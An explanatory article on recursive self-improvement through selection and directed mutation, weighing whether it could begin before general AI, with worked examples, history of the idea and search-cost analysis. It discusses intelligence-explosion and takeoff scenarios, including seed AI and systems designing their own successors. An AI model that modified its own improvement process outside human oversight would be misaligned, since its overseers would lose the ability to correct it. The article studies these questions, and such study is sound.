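# Recursive self-improvement through selection and directed mutation, and whether it could precede general AI

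## What is self-improvement by selection and directed mutation?

Self-improvement by selection and directed mutation is a way for a machine to improve its own design, much as a breeder improves a stock. The machine makes altered copies of the design, tests them, keeps the copies that score best and starts again from those. Unlike a breeder, who relies on chance variation, the machine uses knowledge to guide its alterations. It can also alter the part of itself that proposes them. If both conditions hold, the process might become better at improving the design. Improvement in which a system's gains also make it better at producing later gains is called recursive self-improvement.

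The best-known account of recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) puts this passage first in a chronological list of how writers have defined the idea. Good's machine is past human level before the process begins. Alan Turing had compared making a learning machine to evolution as early as 1950. Selection takes less understanding than design, since a breeder can pick the better of two animals without knowing how to build one. This raises the question of whether self-improvement by selection could start before any machine has human-level general intelligence.

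### The evolutionary loop

Programmers have bred designs in computers since the 1950s, a practice called evolutionary computation. The process starts with a population of candidate designs, stored in a form that a program can copy and change, such as a string of digits or a piece of code. A fitness test runs and scores each candidate. Selection then copies higher-scoring candidates more often, and mutation makes each copy differ from its parent. Many versions also mix parts of two parents. Copies inherit whatever mutation leaves unchanged, so each round builds on the successes of the previous one. The copies replace some or all of the old population, and the process repeats from the fitness test until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

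A toy case shows one full turn. Take a machine with eight switches that works best with all eight on. The loop has no access to that fact and receives only a score, the number of switches in the right position. Four random settings make up the first population, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Candidate | Switches | Score | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10010110 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 01000100 | 2 | 0 |
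| C | 11010011 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 00101010 | 3 | 0 |

The average score is 3.5. Selection here takes the better half, A and C, and copies each of them twice. Mutation flips one switch in each copy, at random:

| Child | Flip | Switches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | third switch, on | 10110110 | 5 |
| A2 | first switch, off | 00010110 | 3 |
| C1 | fifth switch, on | 11011011 | 6 |
| C2 | eighth switch, off | 11010010 | 4 |

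The average has risen to 4.5 and the best score from 5 to 6. Selection accounts for the whole rise in the average, since A and C already averaged 4.5 and the two helpful flips cancel the two harmful ones. Mutation produced the 6, which no parent had scored. Selection alone would never raise the best score above 5, and mutation alone would change the population without consistently improving it.

Many real systems also carry the best parent over unchanged, so the top score cannot fall. Some keep an archive of earlier variants from which they can draw new parents, because a variant with a middling score may still have good descendants. In the toy case, the fitness test is instant and exactly right. In real systems, it often takes most of the computing time and may measure something slightly different from what its designer wanted.

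### Blind and directed mutation

The flips in the example are blind mutations because a random generator picks them without regard to whether they are likely to help. Three of candidate C's eight switches are wrong, so a blind flip has a 37.5% chance of improving it. Directed mutation uses a procedure that makes helpful changes more likely than they would be by chance. A procedure that could identify the wrong switches would improve C every time, making selection unnecessary.

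Most methods of interest fall between these extremes. Mutation is slightly directed if a programmer makes small changes more common than large ones because small ones break a working design less often. It is more directed if a rule records which kinds of change helped in earlier rounds and proposes more of them, or if a program reads the design, examines how it failed the test and suggests a repair. Suppose such a program improves C with 60% of its proposals. Its mutations are directed, since 60% is well above 37.5%, but the other 40% are useless or harmful, so the loop still needs a fitness test to reject them.

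A proposer's place on this scale can change with the designs it works on. One that does well on familiar designs may do no better than chance on unfamiliar ones, and may do worse if its biases favor bad changes. The fair comparison is always with random changes to the same parent under the same test.

In biology, according to *What is mutation?*, John Cairns used "directed" mutation for a different idea, that starving bacteria produce the particular mutations they need. Biologists dispute this idea because it contradicts the principle that mutation comes first and selection afterwards. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates* reports that later experiments pointed to a more ordinary explanation, that starvation makes random mutations more frequent and selection picks out the useful ones. The dispute doesn't arise in computing, because an engineer can build a proposer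 that inspects a design before changing it.

### Language models and agent code

The proposer in most current systems is a language model. This is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training: an automatic procedure adjusts them in small steps, over an enormous body of text, so that the predictions improve, and further training then favours useful answers. To write, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the passage and computes again. Computer code is text too, so a language model can produce an altered version of a program that someone puts in front of it. Once training stops, the weights stay as they are, and the model by itself carries nothing over from one run to the next. Memory, tools and a plan of action have to come from an ordinary program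 around it, the agent code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, accordingly write an agent as a pair,

A = (θ, Σ),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the agent code, which they call the scaffold and divide into prompts (standing instructions), memory, tools and control logic. Other authors call the same thing a harness.

Mutation can change either the model or the agent code. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, and it affects all of the model's behaviour. An edit to the agent code takes effect at once, and a second edit can undo it, so Ren and colleagues describe this route as faster and more reversible. Such edits can still have large effects. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out the goal and the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6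 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard agent code and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

### When improvement is recursive

People use "self-improving" for several processes that have little in common beyond a rising score. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a notation that helps to separate them. They write one round of improvement as

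Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ),

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on it, k counts the rounds, and I is the "improver", everything that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The proposer, the fitness test and the selection rule are all parts of I. What matters is how X and I are related.

In a fixed loop, X is some other product and I stays the same each round. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests decide which to keep. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies it as a precursor to recursive self-improvement because its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating stay largely fixed. Such a loop can produce a long series of better programs without getting better at finding them.

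A self-modifying loop changes the system that runs it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%. The program has improved itself, but the gains run out after a few more passes because the faster version finds the same savings sooner and no new ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, an agent that edits its own agent code, is also self-modifying. A model that revises its answer within one conversation is not, because the revision doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

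Improvement is recursive when it also improves I, making later improvement easier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* cites Hyperagents, a system in which one agent does the tasks and a second, the meta-agent, improves the first. The meta-agent can also be modified, so an edit that made it better at finding faults would benefit every later round.

To count a system as recursive, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) requires the changed improvement process to produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old process would. Reading the system's code is not enough to establish this, because a program may rewrite its own proposer without making it better. A rising score is not enough either, because a fixed loop also produces rising scores. As Liu and colleagues stress, an agent that has become better at its tasks has not necessarily become better at producing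 improvements.

Suppose a system climbs from 50 points to 60 in one round and from 60 to 64 in the next. Restarting the frozen copy of the old process from the same 60 points with the same budget shows whether the system has become better at improving. If the copy reaches only 62, the changes have doubled that round's gain, and the improvement is recursive even though gains are shrinking as the problem gets harder. If the copy also reaches 64, the system has improved without becoming any better at improving.

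Some would reject this standard as too modest. Yampolskiy requires that a system get "better at getting better", and adds that a true case should escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. The system with shrinking gains would not meet that requirement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark elsewhere allows a "prosaic" version in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) loosens the definition in another way, by allowing the improving system to be a whole research arrangement of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, as well as a single program that rewrites itself. The modest standard has the advantage that an experiment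 can check it, but it also admits cases of no practical importance, such as a loop that becomes slightly better at improving itself once and then stalls.

### General AI and what counts as "before"

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not general AI, and neither is a system that only improves code, however good it becomes.

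Organisations define general AI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". OpenAI's 2018 charter, as the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) summarises it in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's definition demands more skill, because the system must outperform people rather than match them, but it leaves out tasks that nobody pays for.

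In September 2026 the disagreement became practical. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither statement named a definition or a test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, declined to call the model AGI. 吴 compares the model's 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to real office work. That gap is hard to reconcile with "nearly all intellectual tasks".

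Whether self-improvement comes before general AI depends partly on how general AI is defined. By Huang's reckoning, general AI had arrived by September 2026, so only a process already under way by then could have come first. By the stricter definition above, general AI has not yet arrived, so every self-improving system so far has come before it. The definition of recursive self-improvement also matters. Favaro and Clark's definition requires an AI that can do all the work of designing its successor without human help. Such an AI is probably already close to general AI, so their definition makes it unlikely that recursive self-improvement will come much earlier. The frozen-copy test does not require such broad ability, and a narrow system could pass it.

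## Why might it begin before general AI?

Self-improvement could begin before general AI if it takes less than human ability to judge designs and suggest changes that sometimes help. Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good supplied most of the parts of this argument in works published between 1950 and 1966. They did not agree on where the process would start, and later writers have not settled the question.

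### Four early accounts

Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to produce the billion or so digits that might let a machine pass as human in conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write a simpler program, a "child machine", and teach it. Nobody could expect to write a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

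Turing expected a human experimenter to work faster than evolution, partly because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage. The experimenter is also "not restricted to random mutations", and after finding the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it. This is directed mutation, but with a person proposing the changes. The comparison therefore supports the value of directing mutations but doesn't show that a limited machine could do it.

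In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann supposes that automata, or self-operating machines, can build only machines simpler than themselves unless they exceed a critical size. Above that threshold, each can build others "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process can become explosive. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted these machines to pass on mutations to their descendants, and valued evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems. Nothing in this account puts the threshold at human intelligence. Bacteria copy themselves without intelligence, and their distant relatives became more complex without it.

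Minsky came closest to saying that self-improvement would come first and produce intelligence. In a 1966 extract that appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he writes that a program can't improve itself substantially without a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He thought the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only much simpler programs. Once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. Yampolskiy quotes another sentence from the same article, which adds that the phenomena people associate with "intelligence" would start to appear as the machine improved.

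*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which Good thought would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought to design. But the argument for an intelligence explosion uses only one of that machine's abilities, designing machines, so a machine that surpassed people only at that would be enough. Good had come close to this point in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951), which suggested that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to superior once it "could do its own programming".

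### The argument in four premises

No one of these authors set out the whole argument, but their parts fit together as follows:

1. A tester can rank designs without understanding them.
2. A proposer of changes need only do better than chance.
3. The search that finds better designs can also find better proposers.
4. None of these steps requires ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

If all four hold, a system much less capable than people in most respects could start to improve its own means of improvement. This argument is only about when the process could start, and progress could still be very slow or stop afterward.

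### Ranking designs without understanding them

A selection loop must be able to recognise an improvement, but it does not need self-understanding, the other of Minsky's two requirements. Natural selection ranks designs without understanding them, and Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Many later writers nevertheless included understanding in the definition. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, describes a self-improving AI as a system that "understands its own behavior" and changes itself for the better.

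Yampolskiy describes several difficulties in recognising an improved program. One is Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. A selection loop does not need such a method, because it runs two programs on the same tasks and compares their scores, but the comparison covers only those tasks. Yampolskiy also warns that faults which do no visible harm could accumulate over the generations, as mutations do in living things, until the system breaks down or evaluates its successors wrongly.

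Most changes to a program help with some tasks and hurt with others. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, no test can show which is more intelligent until somebody decides how much each game counts. A narrow goal avoids this problem, since it is clear what "faster" means for a program that sorts lists. Ranking versions of a program without understanding them is therefore easiest for narrow goals, which is where self-improvement would have to start if it came before general AI. Such ranking is least reliable for general intelligence, so a system might improve itself for a long time in one field without coming any closer to general AI.

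Yampolskiy also says that nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. This hardly matters for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a program that could never find the two factors of a long number can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. But there is no such quick check for other tasks, such as judging a research plan.

Turing also noticed that if rewards and punishments are the only channel from teacher to pupil, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A pass-fail test supplies at most one bit per trial, so specifying a billion arbitrary bits through it would take at least a billion trials. Turing proposed giving the machine other channels, including orders in a symbolic language. A proposer that reads the error messages from a failed run has a similar advantage over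 one that receives only the score, because a single message can show which line went wrong.

### Doing better than chance

The second premise is strictly more than a selection loop needs, since evolution shows that blind mutation can be enough. Directing the mutations changes how many tests the loop needs. If a fraction *p* of a proposer's suggestions are improvements, the loop needs on average 1/*p* tests to find one. A proposer that succeeds once in a million attempts needs a million tests on average, and one that does twice as well still needs 500,000. Neither is much use if a test takes an hour. The premise therefore holds as a condition for starting the loop, but it leaves open whether the loop would make progress in a reasonable time.

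A random search can also work better than an orderly one. Turing thought that a learning machine should contain a random element, because an orderly search may have to go through an enormous stretch with no solutions in it. A random search does well when many acceptable solutions are scattered about, as they probably are for the behaviour of a learning machine. An orderly search can be faster when there is only one solution. In Turing's example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, the only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while drawing numbers at random, with repeats, takes 149 tries on average.

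*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), a review of the arguments for and against unlimited self-improvement, raises a difficulty for any proposer that directs its changes rather than making them at random. A system learns quickly only if it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of answer over others. A stronger bias helps on a narrower range of problems and makes the search more likely to settle on a local maximum, a design that no nearby change improves although better designs exist further away. The bias that lets a proposer beat chance today may therefore hold it back later. Hall answers that the scientific community escapes such traps because its members have different biases, some of which will suit the problem. Keeping a varied population of designs might do something similar for a machine, but only if the proposers vary too.

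### Searching for a better proposer

The improvement is recursive only if the third premise holds. The idea behind that premise dates back to at least 1987. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy credits Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis from that year with a system that applied genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming.

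In principle, a proposer is a program, so a loop can alter it and test the result. But the test takes much more computation than scoring an ordinary design, which the loop can simply run. To score a proposer, the loop must collect many proposals, test each one, and measure the proportion that help. The table assumes that a changed proposer succeeds a fifth more often than the old one. It gives the approximate number of proposals needed from each before the expected difference in their success rates is twice its standard error, a common rough standard for telling a real difference from luck.

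| Old success rate | New success rate | Proposals needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 220,000 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 22,000 |
| 10% | 12% | 2,000 |

The relative gain is the same in every row, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much testing among the poorest proposers as among the best. This gives von Neumann's threshold a practical form. A system can select among its proposers only if they are good enough for it to tell which are better before its testing budget runs out. The threshold depends on the resources each test takes and the size of the gains, and nothing in the calculation links it to human ability.

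Von Neumann's threshold concerned a stricter case, machines that build their successors unaided. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* uses a rank to measure an entity's capacity to generate others, and proves that in most cases rank falls from parent to descendant. A selection loop has two protections against this decline that such a machine lacks. An ordinary computer copies the design exactly, whatever the design's own abilities, and the fitness test discards descendants that have got worse. However, the test must measure the ability to produce improvements, or that ability could decay unnoticed.

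If each system can produce a slightly more capable one, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This holds only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. He notes that it might fail because the qualities people want to amplify may not go together with skill at designing software. Breeding systems for chess, for example, would then produce excellent chess players that were no better at designing their successors. A loop can avoid this by testing proposers on their proposals, though this has the drawback set out in the table.

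If a program rewrites itself and then takes a second to reach an answer that used to take a year, it has improved by any practical measure. Some authors have nevertheless tried to show that no program can improve itself in any deep sense, and Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. The proof counts everything a program might become among its present abilities. That is a legitimate use of "can", but it doesn't rule out practical gains such as speed.

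Mahoney's more informative argument, which Yampolskiy also reports, concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given result. If each program in a sequence writes the next without outside help, anyone can reproduce the *n*th program from the original and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 binary digits of information to what the first program contained. But the bound limits only information, and a short program can be very capable. The bound also applies only to a closed sequence. A loop that draws random mutations and tests its designs on problems in the outside world takes in new information at every round.

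### Whether breadth is needed

The fourth premise is the most disputed, because programming may not be the narrow skill it appears to be. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take human-level AI, so a machine that could solve it could do everything else too. In his paper on types of self-improving software, Yampolskiy puts recursive self-improvement in this class because it requires a program that can write other programs. Hall quotes the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, who gives as a reason that a short description of what a program should do leaves most of it unsaid, and filling the gaps can take arbitrary knowledge of the world. For example, a programmer asked for a booking system has to know that two people cannot sit in one seat.

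Much of this objection no longer holds, because language models write working programs from ordinary descriptions, although they are not general AI by the stricter definition. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but the order has been different. Good's remark of 1951 also works poorly as a single test, because machines that can do a great deal of programming remain weak at other things.

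Self-improvement may not need general AI, but it may still need much of what a general AI would know. Language models got there by training on an enormous range of text, which is how they pick up knowledge like that of the seat in the booking system. Such broad knowledge is still not general AI, so the fourth premise holds as written. There is much less support for the stronger claim that self-improvement could come from a system that knows only about code.

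### The Catch-22 objection

The main objection to an early start is that a machine could not improve on its makers' work until it was at least as able as they are. Recursive self-improvement would then require general AI, so it could not help produce it. Yampolskiy calls this "a kind of 'Catch 22'" and attributes it to J. Storrs Hall, who argued in 2008 that the process needs "hyperhuman" capability to begin. In *Kinds of Minds*, Hall uses "hyperhuman" for a stage similar to superintelligence and "hypohuman" for most existing AIs.

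Hall's review from the previous year offers evidence that could support such a view. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn far more and still do not improve themselves exponentially. Attempts to build self-improving programs had failed for half a century, and the best-known, including EURISKO, eventually stopped improving. Researchers had come to call the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Yampolskiy adds that human programmers already have access to their own source code, their DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

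Hall did not accept that unlimited self-improvement was a fallacy. Evolution faces the same problem as a self-improving program, since each structure it builds increases the number of possible next steps. By that reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not. Science has also kept improving its own methods, although every scientist hits a limit. Hall concluded that human-level AIs would have to rise to the level of research scientists, and form a community, "before there is scope for unlimited feedback". That condition applies only to improvement without a ceiling, and a process can be recursive for a few rounds, or a few hundred, without meeting it. The examples of chimpanzees and DNA are also weaker objections to a selection loop, because both assume that the improver must understand what it improves, whereas breeders changed the DNA of wheat and dogs for thousands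 of years before anybody knew that DNA existed.

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, predicts that general AI will come before recursive self-improvement. For several years, it suggests, people will be able to build general AIs that are too weak to improve themselves explosively, and study them safely. One commenter objected that the only feasible way to reach human level, short of copying a human brain into a computer, might be to build a self-improving system that starts below it. A sceptic replied with the Catch-22. If this starting system is the most intelligent thing that people can design, and is well below human level, "how can it design something more intelligent than itself?"

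The proponent pointed to evolution, which is much less intelligent than people yet produced them. The sceptic replied that evolution is not directed at intelligence and, if it ran again from the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, might not produce anything like humans in the same time. The sceptic added that evolution's push towards intelligence is weak and noisy, since a chimpanzee is smarter than a lion but not generally fitter, and our own species nearly died out about 70,000 years ago. The proponent conceded the point about a rerun but held that intelligence in human ancestors grew too fast for this to be pure luck. Another participant argued that even though evolution made something smarter than itself, very inefficiently, it does not follow that people can build something less intelligent than themselves that will efficiently make something smarter than itself.

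This last point is logically correct, and it limits what the evolutionary reply can show. Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that only an intelligent designer can produce intelligence. But it doesn't guarantee that an engineer could do the same with the resources available, so the Catch-22 can still be defended as a narrower claim about resources. The sceptic's doubts about rerunning evolution matter less for a machine, because its builders can choose a fitness test that rewards the ability they want.

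The proponent then predicted that progress would be slow until researchers found a powerful mathematical theory of intelligence. With such a theory, building a "pseudo-narrow" self-modifying AI would be more efficient than improving AI "brick by brick". The system would be narrow because its main skill was designing AI, but only "pseudo" narrow because the AI it designed would be general. The sceptic doubted that a narrow system below human level could be good at designing general AI, and said that automating the step from a specification to a working program probably required general AI or something close to it. Both were wrong about something important. Language models have since automated that step for many programs, and they did not arise from a mathematical theory of intelligence.

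The minimum intelligence needed to start recursive self-improvement is unknown. Yampolskiy guesses that it is about human level, but accepts that a system below that level "can't be excluded".

### Later views on the order of events

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned for self-improvement to start early, with a "seed AI", a small program that could take over the work of improving itself while still well short of its eventual ability. Soares explains the appeal in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* In 2003 nothing in AI worked very well, so it seemed that researchers would have to understand intelligence to make progress, and that anyone who did could write a clean, simple program able to continue the work on its own. A reader of the essay replied that MIRI, under its earlier name, had intended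 to build such a system. The argument from selection also allows for an early start, but a seed AI would improve itself by understanding its own code, which selection is supposed to make unnecessary.

Deep learning, the training of very large networks on data, then produced capable systems that nobody understood in this way. Soares writes that the "big update" was that people might fumble their way to a powerful general AI before it did much self-improvement, though he still gives self-improvement a decent chance of playing an important early role. His view is close to Good's order of events, although he is a colleague of the person who had done most to promote the alternative.

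In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea of a single seed. He argues that growth comes from many small innovations, made in many places and shared, and seldom from one decisive insight. Soares, an opponent of this position, sums it up as "The power is in the culture". If Hanson is right, improvement will begin early, because small gains don't require great ability, but no one program will improve itself far ahead of the rest. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same point by imagining a hive of rather unintelligent bees trying to build an artificial bee. Even if they succeeded, the new bee would be far less capable than the hive. The people and software that work on AI are already far more capable together than any individual, so on this view the feedback starts sooner and builds more slowly than it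 would with a lone machine.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before there is an AI that is very good at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Hall, who thinks that human ancestors crossed "some mental watershed", notes that chimpanzees share nearly all our genes and are endangered while people live everywhere, and that Neanderthal technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small shift in selection could bring a sudden gain. AI developers are always trying to improve useful abilities, so they should find the mediocre stages on the way. This argument makes it quite likely that a weak self-improver will come before general AI, but less likely that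 it will matter much by itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described AI development as a collection of separate tasks, such as proposing architectures, writing code, running tests and comparing results. Specialised systems could take over these tasks one by one, and each improvement in the tools would speed up work on the next. AI development as a whole would then improve recursively without a general agent or a program that rewrites itself. Friction between the parts could still slow this process. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from Interconnects, predicts that AI models will become central to building AI models, but that progress will look "more linear than exponential" because loss and repetition increase as developers add agents and computing power.

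## How much search does blind selection need, and how much does direction save?

Testing designs uses most of a selection loop's resources, so a fair way to compare blind and directed mutation is to count the designs each has to test. That number depends on the mutations and on the fitness test, especially on whether a partly right design scores better than an entirely wrong one.

### Twenty yes-or-no choices

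A design made up of 20 yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If only one combination is right and the test reports only success or failure, a design with 19 correct choices scores the same as a design with none, so selection can't favor designs that are closer to the right one. Finding the right combination by drawing at random then takes about a million tests on average, or half that if the program never repeats a combination.

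A test can also give partial credit by counting the correct choices. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes the simplest loop that can use this information, which has one parent and one child. The loop starts from a random design, copies it, and flips each of the *n* choices in the copy with probability 1/*n*. If the child scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the next parent.

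Suppose *s* choices are still wrong. A mutation certainly helps if it flips one of those and leaves the other 19 choices alone. For any particular wrong choice, the chance of this is 1/20 × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 1 in 53, so the loop waits on average at most 53/*s* tests for its next improvement. That is about five tests when ten choices are wrong, and 53 when only one is. Adding the waits from *s* = 20 down to *s* = 1 gives an upper limit for the whole search. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) uses a slightly looser limit that is easier to write,

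e · *n* · H(*n*),

where e is about 2.718 and H(*n*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For 20 choices H(*n*) is about 3.6, and the limit is 196 tests.

The true average is lower, because a random start already has about half the choices right and because some mutations that flip several choices also help. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) calculated the average much more precisely. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the resulting formula as e*n* ln *n* − 1.8925*n* + (e/2) ln *n* + 0.5978, which comes to about 130 tests for 20 choices.

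A perfectly directed proposer flips only choices that are wrong. It needs about 10 tests, since a random start has 10 wrong choices on average. The table also gives these figures for a design with 1,000 choices.

| Search | Tests for 20 choices | Tests for 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, no partial credit | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| Blind, partial credit | 130 | 17,000 |
| Perfectly directed, partial credit | 10 | 500 |

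For 20 choices, partial credit cuts the search about 8,000-fold, and direction then cuts it another 13-fold. For 1,000 choices, direction still saves only a factor of 34, while partial credit saves a factor with almost 300 digits. Much of what direction saves here can also be saved without any knowledge of which choices are wrong. With 20 choices, a program that flips each choice once, in order, and undoes any flip that lowers the score will finish in 20 tests.

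Richard Dawkins made the same point about partial credit with text in *The Blind Watchmaker*. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* recounts that typing at random would take far longer than the lifetime of the universe to produce a particular 28-character line of Shakespeare. A program that copied a random line with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy most resembled the target, needed 43 rounds. Each round tested many copies, but the total was still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible lines.

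Both examples are unusually favorable to blind mutation. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) proves that, for the one-parent loop, no scoring rule with a single best design is easier than counting correct choices. Real tests are usually less helpful, and some mislead. Suppose a test gives a point for every *wrong* choice, except that the fully correct design scores highest. The loop will reach the design with all 20 choices wrong and can then escape only by flipping all of them at once, which takes about 10²⁶ tests on average. Drawing designs at random would be far quicker, as it also was in Richard Friedberg's experiments with self-altering programs in the late 1950s.

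### When direction saves more

Direction saves much more when the test gives no partial credit. Suppose a proposer suggests complete designs and gets each of the 20 choices right with 90% probability. About 12% of its designs (0.9²⁰) are entirely right, so it needs about eight tests on average, while random drawing needs about a million. A proposer that gets each choice right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, still needs only about 27,000. The advantage on each choice multiplies across the design, so even a little knowledge greatly reduces the number of tests.

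Direction also saves more when helpful changes are rare. In the 20-choice problem, a random flip has at least a 1 in 20 chance of correcting something until the design is finished, so perfect direction can improve the odds at most 20-fold. The odds are much worse for computer code. *Satori-SWE* (2025), a paper on a system for repairing software, notes that random changes often break a program's syntax or meaning, for example by leaving a variable undefined. The system therefore uses a language model to propose changes.

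Suppose a program needs ten improvements in a row, and selection rewards each one as it is found. If one random edit in a million is an improvement, blind mutation takes ten million tests on average. A proposer that is right once in ten attempts takes 100. Partial credit is still necessary, because without it the loop would have to find all ten improvements together, but the number of tests then depends mostly on how often the proposer is right.

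### No free lunch

A proposer can't be better than chance at everything. David Wolpert and William Macready published the formal version of this claim, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. It concerns black-box search, in which a program has only the scores of the designs it has tested. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), any two such methods that follow fixed rules and never repeat a test perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores to designs. Therefore, no method beats random search on that average.

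In the 20-choice problem without partial credit, a proposer that expects most answers to be "yes" might start with the all-"yes" design and work down to the all-"no" design. It would find an all-"yes" target on its first test and an all-"no" target on its last, the 1,048,576th. If every combination is equally likely to be the target, this order takes an average of 524,288.5 tests, as does any other order. Starting with "yes" answers saves time only if targets with many of them are more common.

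*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares a program that always moves towards better scores with one that always moves towards worse scores. Across all possible problems, each beats the other equally often. Nobody uses the second program because the problems people care about are a small, unusual subset. Most possible ways of assigning scores have no pattern, so one design's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar designs.

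In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state exactly when the theorem holds for a class of equally likely problems. The class must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the scores among the designs always produces another problem in the class. The 20-choice problem without partial credit meets this condition, because a shuffle only moves the one winning score to a different combination. With partial credit it does not, because designs that differ in one choice always have scores that differ by one point, and a shuffle would almost certainly destroy this pattern. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problem classes that arise in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

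The theorem therefore allows a proposer that works well on most real tasks, but it limits where the advantage can come from. Even the blind one-parent loop relies on a fact about the problem, that similar designs tend to have similar scores, because it makes only small changes to the parent. A better proposer needs more specific information, and one that gets it by reading the design is no longer doing black-box search.

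*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) cites a related proof by the computer scientist George Montañez that no single method can perform well on a large fraction of all search problems. This supports Hall's warning about bias, since any change to a proposer means guessing which problems will come next.

### Gradient descent

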